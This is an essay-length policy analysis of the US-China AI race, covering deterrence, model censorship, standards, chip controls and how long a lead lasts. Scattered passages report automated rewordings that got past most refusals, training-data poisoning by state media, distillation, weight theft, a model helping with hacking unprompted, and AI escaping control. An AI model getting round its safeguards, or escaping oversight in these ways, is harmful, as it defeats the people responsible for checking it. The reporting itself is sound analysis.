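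This logic weakens when states want more than security at home. The United States has promised to defend Japan and the Philippines, and China wants Taiwan, so cheating on an AI agreement could matter even if both nuclear arsenals stayed safe. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* also criticizes Glaser for avoiding the question of what institutions would make such cooperation work.

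### Why the superpowers kept racing

The United States and the Soviet Union were mutually vulnerable by the late 1960s, yet both went on to build thousands more weapons. The argument so far implies that they should have lost interest in who had the better ones. The interim agreement of 1972, part of the first strategic arms limitation talks, froze land-based missile launchers at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. American strategic warheads roughly doubled over the decade, and the Soviet total grew even faster. The Senate reacted to the 1972 numbers much as Grieco would have predicted, passing an amendment by Henry Jackson urging that no future treaty leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union.

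In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Brendan Green, who had defended damage limitation with Austin Long, argues that American leaders raced because they did not trust the stalemate to last. They could not be sure how secure either arsenal was, and they feared that allies and enemies would act on any apparent change in the balance. Green adds that they thought their country was better at improving weapons than at paying for large numbers of them, since Congress disliked the expense. So they used arms control to restrict numbers, where the Soviets had the advantage, and competed in missile accuracy and in tracking submarines.

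Green's account fits Powell's model if the two sides can change how much they would lose in a war. In the example above, that loss stays at 100. If one side hoped that research would cut its own losses to 3, both sides would care a great deal about who was ahead in research. The superpowers were competing over whether mutual vulnerability would continue.

Even two states with secure arsenals may struggle to relax and share the benefits of AI, because each government also has to believe that its arsenal will stay secure. AI is the technology that people most often expect to undermine that security. China has more reason to worry than the Soviet Union did, because its arsenal is smaller.

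The Cold War suggests that a rival may race even when the prize is small. That makes restraint harder to arrange, but it does not make the prize bigger. The superpowers also did not treat every gain for one side as a loss for the other. In 1972 the Soviet Union bought about a quarter of the American wheat crop, with American subsidies and credit. Meanwhile, Washington and its allies restricted exports of computers and precision machine tools through a joint committee known as CoCom, to try to stop the Soviet Union from building better missiles.

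### Is China racing?

The American government describes its aim in relative terms. Its AI plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's goal of "global AI dominance". VOA reports that Trump does not want to share the American lead with China. But in December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues take the repeated loosening of chip controls as a sign that Washington has not consistently adopted a racing posture either.

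China's official plans put adoption first. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A country could meet these targets with models well short of the frontier. In 2025 Chinese regulators also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chips, which a government trying to reach superintelligence as soon as possible would probably want. The policy makes more sense as a way to build up China's own chip industry, though that could also be preparation for a longer race.

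Some evidence points the other way. China's 2017 national AI plan set the goal of making the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, says it is pursuing AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate goal. But company ambitions are not state policy, and American companies also spoke of superintelligence before Washington did.

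Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has yet imposed the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from lighter regulation, though some of the people who tell the story probably believe it.

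The public evidence therefore suggests that China is competing hard in AI but not racing to superintelligence. A secret programme could still exist, since it would leave little public trace, though the data centres it needed would be hard to hide. The larger worry is that Beijing could change course quickly, because the engineers and chips it uses to spread AI through the economy could also build more powerful models. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if the American story becomes widely believed, as we would expect in a trust game.

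Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel reported by VOA that talks are harder because China is still close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. A country in that position has little reason to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

### Which gains a rival can share

Medicine is the clearest shared gain. If Chinese researchers used AI to find a cancer drug, American patients could take it too, and the profits China earned would matter little next to the lives saved. One important exception is biological knowledge that can help make weapons as well as vaccines.

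Other countries would share some of the benefits of China's growth through better and cheaper goods, but a richer China could also buy a larger army. If two economies started at the same size and grew at 10 percent and 5 percent a year, the faster-growing one would be about 60 percent larger after a decade. An advantage of that size could decide a conventional war in Asia.

When AI finds a flaw in software that both countries use, a government can publish a repair, which protects both countries, or keep the flaw secret as a weapon. Accidents are easier to agree about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the planned talks on AI incidents would probably focus on serious harm that benefits neither government, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Even so, a report of an accident can reveal what a country's systems can do, and the consultant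 Paul Triolo expects the incident channel to last only if both sides can protect sensitive information.

Military intelligence is the most rivalrous use of AI. If AI helped the United States find Chinese missile launchers, China would lose as much security as the United States gained, and would probably respond by building more launchers or putting more of them on alert. Both governments have more reason to fear a rival's lead in military intelligence than in medicine or trade, because finding a rival's launchers is how a state would reduce the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war.

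## Judge the prize of shaping values and rules

Besides better weapons and faster growth, some advocates of winning the AGI race want the AI that the world uses to reflect democratic values. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both say a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do.

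A country that leads in AI could shape other countries' AI through the values built into its models, and through technical standards, exports of chips and cloud services, and international bodies. Nuclear weapons offer little protection against this kind of influence, since no government would threaten nuclear war because its citizens preferred foreign AI. The White House claims on its *AI Action Plan* page that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". But the country that reaches AGI first may not have the largest ecosystem. It could keep its AGI in a secret laboratory, and a country that came second could still supply half the world.

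### Values built into models

During training, a company decides which requests its model will refuse and how the model will describe disputed events. People who use the model for news or schoolwork rarely see those decisions.

Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that threatens national unity or social stability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models each refused between 10 and 60 percent of them, while the other five each refused at most 2.8 percent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The Chinese model with the fewest refusals was released before the rules took effect, which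 suggests that the law affects refusals, though Pan and Xu warn that their comparison can't prove it.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what triggers the refusals by asking ten models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition. They changed only the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese models refused 86.1 percent of the requests set in China and 24.0 percent of the same requests set abroad. They also refused about half of the requests to mobilise people in support of the government, so they seem to treat organising as more sensitive than criticism. American models showed a weaker version of the same pattern, refusing 22.9 percent of the requests set in China and none of those set abroad.

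A Kenyan who asked a Chinese model for help with a petition to Nairobi would therefore usually get it, though a refusal rate of 24 percent is still high. The developer's country seems to matter much less on ordinary policy. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss election questionnaire that covered topics such as the minimum wage. The American, Chinese and European models clustered on the centre-left, and country of origin did not predict a model's position. This result is compatible with heavy censorship of a few subjects, since the Chinese government has no stake in Swiss wages. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, found some censorship in Western, Chinese and Russian models, mostly tailored to each developer's domestic audience.

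Chinese models have spread widely without being the best. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers had about 17 percent of recent downloads from Hugging Face, the main library of open models, which anyone can download and run. That was slightly more than large American companies had. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one company may download a model many times and another may download it once and serve millions of people. OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, reported that Chinese open models rose from about 1 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025. Its customers are mostly programmers looking for low prices, so the share among ordinary users is probably smaller.

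Open models may spread their restrictions to other models. DeepSeek's R1 passes its censorship on to smaller models that developers train on its answers, according to research summarised in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). But users can remove restrictions. In 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions Beijing censors. Liu and colleagues also tested 144 requests for help with authoritarian politics, and an automated search for new wordings got past 74.5 percent of the Chinese models' refusals in English.

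A government can influence the models its rival builds. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 1.64 percent of the Chinese documents in a large public training collection closely matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. The researchers then trained an American open model on 6,400 articles scripted by the Chinese government. Asked in Chinese about China's leaders and institutions, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model almost 80 percent of the time. Commercial American models also answered more favourably in Chinese than in English. Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models reproduce state-media phrases more often than those in the paper. Reaching AGI first would not by itself fix this, because the winner's models would still learn from text that other governments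 had shaped.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is a shared specification that lets different companies' products work together. AI standards could cover how a software agent proves who it is acting for, or which tests a medical system must pass before a hospital buys it. Some of these choices are political, since detailed logs of users' requests would help both safety inspectors and secret police.

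Suppose a shared American standard is worth 2 to the United States and 1 to China, a shared Chinese standard is worth 1 to the United States and 2 to China, and incompatible standards are worth 0 to both. Either shared standard is an equilibrium, since neither country gains by switching alone. A country that publishes early and persuades enough companies to build to its design can make its standard the shared one, because its rival does better by joining than by holding out.

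The best recent example of an AI company setting a widely used standard didn't require AGI. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. OpenAI, Google and Chinese companies such as Alibaba adopted it within months. Anthropic's position as one of the leading developers surely helped. But anyone may use the protocol for free, so its success gives Washington almost no leverage over the companies that rely on it.

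### Chips and cloud services

A country that runs its ministries and hospitals on foreign chips and data centres needs the supplier for spare parts, updates and sometimes permission to expand. The supplier's government can attach conditions, such as keeping the equipment away from a rival's army, and can threaten to cut off sales.

American policy now tries to build this kind of dependence. CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, contrasts President Biden's focus on restricting advanced chips with Trump's promotion of American technology abroad. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration proposed to export a "full AI technology stack", from hardware to standards, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", as quoted in Axios' *White House releases AI action plan* (2025). Trump signed an order the same day that set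 up the American AI Exports Program to promote these packages, according to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025).

Buyers may resist an all-or-nothing package. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* warns that it will make other countries more worried about depending on the United States. The Atlantic Council adds that US export controls limit what American companies can sell in a full package. Using this leverage also weakens it, because a government that has been cut off once will look for a second supplier.

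An AGI lead would improve a country's chip supply only slowly. American companies design the leading AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them, and new factories take years to build. AGI might speed up design and construction, but a country with weaker models and plenty of chips to sell could still win customers.

### International bodies

Governments use international bodies to agree on safety tests, definitions and codes of conduct, which national regulators may then copy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* includes countering Chinese influence in these bodies among its aims. According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the administration dislikes many of the bodies' proposals but fears that China will fill the void if the United States stays away.

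China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in July 2025, three days after the American plan. Beijing gave the United Nations a central role and offered to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai and warned of an AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

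On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 8 more joined soon afterwards, most of them from Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba among the founders. China attracted these members while its best models were still behind America's. It is too early to say whether the organisation will change how anyone uses AI, since SESEC reports that it has not yet settled its leadership or governance. Members can also keep buying American chips.

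### Reaching AGI first or spreading AI widely

*General-purpose technologies*, such as electricity and computers, improve many industries at once. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely through its economy gains the most from it, even if another country leads in inventing or producing it. Germany led in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and standardised production across many industries and trained many ordinary mechanical engineers. Japan led in important parts of the electronics industry in the 1980s, but the United States put computers to wider use.

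In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that a state could similarly gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy rather than by leading its development. However, Ding's theory is about productivity at home, not influence abroad, so applying it to the four channels extends his argument.

| Channel | What reaching AGI first could add | What else decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|
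| Values in models | Users who want the best model | Price, openness, languages, trust |
| Standards | A chance to publish first | How many companies build to the standard |
| Chips and cloud | Faster chip design, later faster building | Factories, finance, export rules |
| International bodies | A scarce technology to offer or withhold | Diplomacy, aid, turning up |

How much an early lead matters in the first two rows depends on whether customers stay. Suppose a leader's models hold 60 percent of the world market for two years and its rival's hold 40 percent, and then the two split the market equally. Over ten years the leader averages 52 percent and the rival 48. If the early customers never switched, the averages would be 60 and 40. Switching is easy when software works with any model, but it would be harder to leave a model that has learned years of a company's habits. Rivals may also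 copy a leading model quickly, which would make an equal split more likely.

AGI might not fit Ding's pattern. He thinks new technologies spread slowly partly because countries need many trained people to adapt them to each workplace, and AGI could do much of that work itself. The leading country could then offer foreign governments a ready-made workforce of AI software engineers and administrators, though it would still need data centres to run them and customers willing to let a foreign power's system handle their tax records. If progress is slow enough for those obstacles to matter, the prize goes mostly to the country that spreads AI widely. A race that moved engineers and chips out of ordinary products and into a secret project could make that prize harder to win.

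### Could early AI fix values for a very long time?

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, give a stronger reason to care who is ahead. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, and that some choices made in those years could become permanent, a danger they call *value lock-in*. If the choices did last, even a short lead at the right moment could matter more than all the exports and treaties combined.

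Human institutions change partly because their founders die and the people who replace them disagree about what the rules mean. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how AI could remove these causes. A government could train AI systems to hold a detailed set of values, keep many exact copies, and use the copies to detect and correct any drift in those values. It could consult the systems on what the founders would have wanted and rely on them to enforce it. Such a regime would not face succession crises or depend on soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

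But the regime would also have to survive outside pressure. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that an institution could last for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A leader that could disarm its rivals would not need their agreement. But the United States cannot impose a permanent world order on China and Russia if they can still retaliate, and China could not impose one on the United States for the same reason.

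This limit leaves countries without nuclear weapons exposed, and two powers could each make their own system permanent, dividing the world for good. MacAskill and Moorhouse also discuss the resources of space, where early claims could last. A nuclear threat over an asteroid would be even less believable than one over a reef, so a rival's arsenal might do little to stop a leader from taking most of those resources. Taking them would require a large industry in space, which no country is close to having.

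Someone who gives equal weight to every future generation might answer that even a small chance of a good lock-in justifies racing, because so many lives depend on it. But a bad lock-in would affect just as many lives, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that developing AGI recklessly could itself lock in poor values, an outcome MacAskill calls a "mistopia". If racing adds one percentage point to the chance of a good permanent outcome and two points to the chance of an equally large permanent loss, a longer future makes racing worse. The number of future lives therefore doesn't justify racing without evidence that racing improves the odds.

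### Whether a race damages what it defends

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American victory could end liberal democracy in the United States. Whoever controlled the winning system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment, would have an overwhelming advantage over everyone else in the country, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A race also pushes developers to work quickly and in secret, while legislation and public debate need time and openness.

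Their argument assumes, as Aschenbrenner's does, that superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of any great power. Part of it holds without that assumption, because nuclear weapons don't protect Congress, the courts or voters from a president. A system far too weak to disarm China could still help a president monitor opponents or replace officials who would refuse illegal orders. If nuclear deterrence survives, the domestic danger therefore shrinks much less than the international prize. A slower programme could also put too much power in a few hands, but it would leave more time to write rules and test them in court.

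The signs so far are mild. According to Akin's summary, one of the orders Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise accuracy, objectivity and "ideological neutrality". Supporters see this as a way to remove bias, but it also gives officials a say in which political answers count as neutral, and companies that want federal contracts have a reason to please them. The order covers only what agencies buy, whereas China's rules cover services offered to the public. American domestic politics probably explains the order better than competition with China does.

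Competition over values can also improve a country. Mary Dudziak's *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000) showed that Soviet propaganda about segregation gave American officials a reason to support civil rights, because racism at home was weakening American influence in Asia and Africa. That pressure worked because foreigners could see how the United States treated its own citizens, but they would not be able to see how it ran a secret AGI project.

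## Estimate how long a lead would last

The leader in the market example above was two years ahead. No company or country has a lead that long in AI today. The best Chinese models trail the best American ones by about four to eight months, depending on who measures and how. Whether a six-month lead matters very little or a great deal depends on how quickly a state can turn a better model into something its rival can't match.

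### How followers catch up

A leader has to find out which ideas work, and its followers can skip the ones that failed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider close behind another can keep the same speed with far less effort.

Followers learn from what leaders publish, and sometimes from a product's success alone. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's leading models. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the method mostly secret. Competitors now knew that the approach worked, though, and DeepSeek published a comparable model, R1, four months later.

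Hiring spreads knowledge that nobody writes down, though so far it has helped the United States more than China. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Chinese companies pay about an eighth as much as the leading American ones and have fewer chips for experiments, so they struggle to win people back.

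Another channel is *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that succeed. A follower can skip that step by collecting the finished solutions. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 percent after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

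The share of China's progress that comes from copying is harder to estimate. Beijing denies the American accusations, and Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that the simplest explanation for the results of Z.ai, a leading Chinese developer, is that the company is very good at its work.

A rival that stole a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, would close the gap in model quality at once. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a framework that grades security from 1 to 5, where a company at level 5 can stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Most observers place AI companies at 2 or 3, and the companies could not reach 4 or 5 within a few months.

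The Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot also publish the weights of leading models. Once one of them catches up, its Chinese competitors can too, as can any government with enough chips to run the model.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index. It used this index to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it wins in at least 5 percent of simulated re-runs of the scoring. If its score has to be higher outright, the lag is six months.

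The gap in points suggests a lead closer to the longer estimate. Open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Chinese open models against older American ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on the short tasks and one almost seven months older on the 32-step attack. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them, and warns that the results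 can't be used to predict whether open models will match the larger jumps that American models made in April.

Newer results put the lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture, and six to seven months in October on cyber tasks. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, made a similar estimate for DeepSeek V4.

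| Measurement | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Open and closed models, general index | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general index | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American models, nine tests | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyber | 4 to 7 |
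| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber | 6 to 7 |

The lower figures probably understate the lag. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, and *How far behind are open models* estimates that such tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Two of CAISI's nine tests used questions that developers could not have trained on, which may help explain why CAISI estimated a longer lag. American companies also don't always release their best models, so any comparison of released models misses part of their lead.

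Rankings on release day are a poor guide to how long a lead will last. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the leading American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had reset the race overnight. By mid-September, K3 had fallen from third to ninth in the ranking quoted in Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 fell well short of the best American models at offensive hacking when AISI and CAISI tested it together.

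### What chip controls add

The United States restricts China's access to the best AI chips, the machines that make them and the fast memory they need. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China but has only about 16 times as much, because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent American chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American data centre.

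Researchers estimate that China should be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, twice its actual lag of six and a half months. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, credits distillation with closing about half the gap and considers it as useful to Chinese companies as having four times as many chips.

If a computing advantage of 16 to 1, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. By this rule of thumb, halving China's computing power would add only about three months to a lead, and a two-year lead would require an advantage of about 170 to 1, even with no copying. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping distillation, writes that stopping it and closing the loopholes in chip controls might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The rule of thumb supports the bottom of that range. Reaching the top would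 require far tighter controls or AI research that speeds itself up.

The controls work where governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to limit chip shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent. But the rules do not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it.

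Anthropic says its latest measures against distillation have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 percent, but doubts this will last. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that limits on chips and copying could increase China's lag to as much as nine months. The chip limits also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, but for now its companies are short of memory, since only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips this year use memory made in China.

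### Weapons take longer than models

A better model has to be turned into weapons before it can destroy a ship. Suppose the leader's model can design a much better drone, and the rival gets an equally good model six months later. Each side needs a year to design and test the drone and two years to build a full fleet at a steady rate.

| Months after the leader's breakthrough | Leader's fleet | Rival's fleet |
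|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 25% | 0% |
| 24 | 50% | 25% |
| 36 | 100% | 75% |
| 42 | 100% | 100% |

With a 6-month lead and a 24-month build time, the leader is never ahead by more than a quarter of a fleet. In general, its largest advantage, as a share of a full fleet, is the length of the lead divided by the time it takes to build the fleet. Manufacturing capacity can matter more than having the better AI model. If the rival builds twice as fast, it overtakes the leader at month 24, and China already makes most of the world's small drones.

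Three years is a short time to field a new weapon. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2025 that major American weapons programmes were taking almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. The Pentagon tried to move faster with Replicator, a programme announced in August 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. It had fielded only hundreds by the deadline, according to press reports.

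AGI might shorten the design and production cycle. If design took four months and production eight, the same six-month lead would give the leader three quarters of a fleet before the rival had any drones. Mines, machine tools and test ranges would limit how much the cycle could shorten, but the leader's advantage grows quickly as production time falls toward the length of the lead.

Software takes almost no time to produce, so almost the whole lead is usable in hacking, code-breaking and the analysis of satellite images. The lead also runs out quickly in these areas. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, an open model, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes.

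### How long nuclear leads lasted

The Soviet Union had capable physicists, spies in the American bomb project and a government willing to spend whatever it took, yet it needed years to match each major American advance.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, first test | July 1945 | August 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage thermonuclear bomb, first test | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
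| Land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads, in service | 1970 | 1975 | About 5 years |

These gaps also depend on what counts as catching up. In August 1953, nine months after the first American thermonuclear test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion. But the design was less powerful and could not be scaled up in the same way. Similarly, an AI model can match the leading model on an easy test and fail on a hard one.

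Nuclear leads lasted longer than AI leads partly because a bomb needs scarce material as well as a design. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) reports estimates that the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in 1949, could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. The stolen design therefore saved perhaps two or three years, but the Soviets still had to find uranium and build reactors. A stolen AI model is more useful than a stolen bomb design because it works as soon as the thief has chips to run it, though the number of chips limits how many copies can run at once. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* notes that China might not be able to compete even with the same models as the United States. With 16 times the computing power, the leader could run 16 AI engineers for each of its rival's.

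Being first could also backfire. The United States declined to negotiate a ban on multiple warheads when it was ahead. But Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads, which threatened the American land-based force. Henry Kissinger, who was national security adviser at the time of that decision, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences more carefully.

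### If AI speeds up AI research

Everything so far assumes that AI progress keeps roughly its present speed. If AI took over more of the work of improving AI, progress could become much faster. If research became ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace. A lead that large might well bring a decisive military advantage over a rival without nuclear weapons.

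Whether research keeps speeding up depends on how fast the easy ideas run out. If each doubling of AI's ability doubles the speed of research, but the next doubling takes *X* times as much research, then each doubling takes *X*/2 times as long as the one before. In this example, the first doubling takes 12 months and the follower stays six months behind throughout.

- If *X* is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, then 9, then less than 7, and so on. The leader begins about 1.4 times as capable as the follower and is nearly seven times as capable after 43 months.
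- If *X* is 3, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months. After three years the leader is only about 1.2 times as capable.

So a lead that stays constant in months can become overwhelming or fade, depending on whether *X* is below or above 2. Researchers do not know which it is. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite published arguments on both sides, and evidence of diminishing returns from adding computing power and data.

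The objection is stronger for the United States for two reasons. It has more chips, so it could run more automated researchers even if Chinese models were equally good. And a company whose best model is doing valuable research has a reason to keep it in-house, which would leave followers with nothing new to distil. Theft, however, weakens the objection. Delaney points out that there may never be a large lead if a laggard can still steal weights deep into an intelligence explosion, and a government that saw itself falling behind would assign its best spies to stealing them.

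The evidence from 2026 on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. Anthropic writes that developers increasingly use AI to help train new AI models. The company is in a position to know, but it also uses the point to argue for tighter controls on China. Epoch's general index of test scores went from rising 6 points a year to rising 14 after reasoning models appeared in late 2024, but the rate has stayed constant since. Test scores are a crude measure of research speed, though, and faster research inside a company would take time to show up in released models.

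In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including the two that lead its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. But models that can't replace human researchers could still make them much faster. The lag figures are also inconclusive. Epoch's estimate of the gap between open and closed models grew only from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in early 2026, while AISI found a narrower gap on cyber tasks than a year before.

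### When following beats leading

A *fast follower* lets others pay for a breakthrough and then copies it quickly, which can be cheap in AI. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. The copies can also be cheaper to run. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with the American model it had caught up with, using short hacking tasks that both solved every time. At the developers' advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the American model cost $12.50.

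Suppose being in front is worth 1 unit a month, a lead lasts six months, and staying in front costs 10 units more than following. Leading is then 4 units worse than following. But the lead might become permanent, because AI research speeds itself up or the leader stops the follower from copying it. If a permanent lead is worth 60 units, leading is better when the chance of getting one is above 4/54, or about 7 percent. If nuclear deterrence survives, the follower keeps its territory and government, so a permanent lead might be worth only 24 units. That raises the threshold to 4/18, or about 22 percent. Including the added risk of disaster from moving fast would raise both thresholds.

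A follower's main risk is that it depends on a rival. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of fresh material to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. Copying also makes it hard to get ahead, since a distilled model learns what the leader's model can already do. A follower may also copy abilities without the safeguards. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, it helped with exploit development and hacking without objection.

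The United States is already ahead, so the practical question is how much it should give up for a few more months, whether to gain an advantage or to have more time for safety work. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough to slow down, and none had a clear answer. The policies she examined seemed to assume that a larger lead is always better.

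## Count the costs that do not shrink with the prize

A country that would gain less from winning the race should accept less danger to win it. How much less depends on whether the dangers shrink too. Nuclear weapons protect a country from other governments, so a rival that trusts its arsenal has less reason to go to war over AI. But nuclear weapons don't prevent accidents in a country's own laboratories, and if an AI system escaped human control, the damage could reach every country, including those that never raced.

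### A race that is dangerous on its own assumptions

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' assumption that the first country with ASI would gain a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear-armed rivals. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race. Rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Its developers could lose control of a system more powerful than any army, or keep control and use it to take power at home. The danger of a domestic power grab largely remains if deterrence survives.

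They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that the assumption makes it worse, because an AI that could defeat the great powers could also defeat the country that built it. They argue that the assumption also makes loss of control more probable, because a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves too quickly for rivals to follow. Methods for controlling one system might then fail on a far more capable successor, and there would be little time to invent new ones.

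If deterrence survives, the danger of losing control of AI depends partly on why it survives. If the reason is that AI improves gradually, researchers would also have more time to learn to control it. If the reason is that submarines are hard to find however clever the searcher is, AI could still become far more capable than its developers. Nuclear threats would be of little use against such a system, because they work on governments with cities and territory to lose, while an uncontrolled AI might run as many copies on computers in many countries, including the one making the threat.

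Katzke and Futerman also give an example of why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds ASI, and a 20 percent chance that China builds ASI if the United States holds back. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building looks like the smaller risk.

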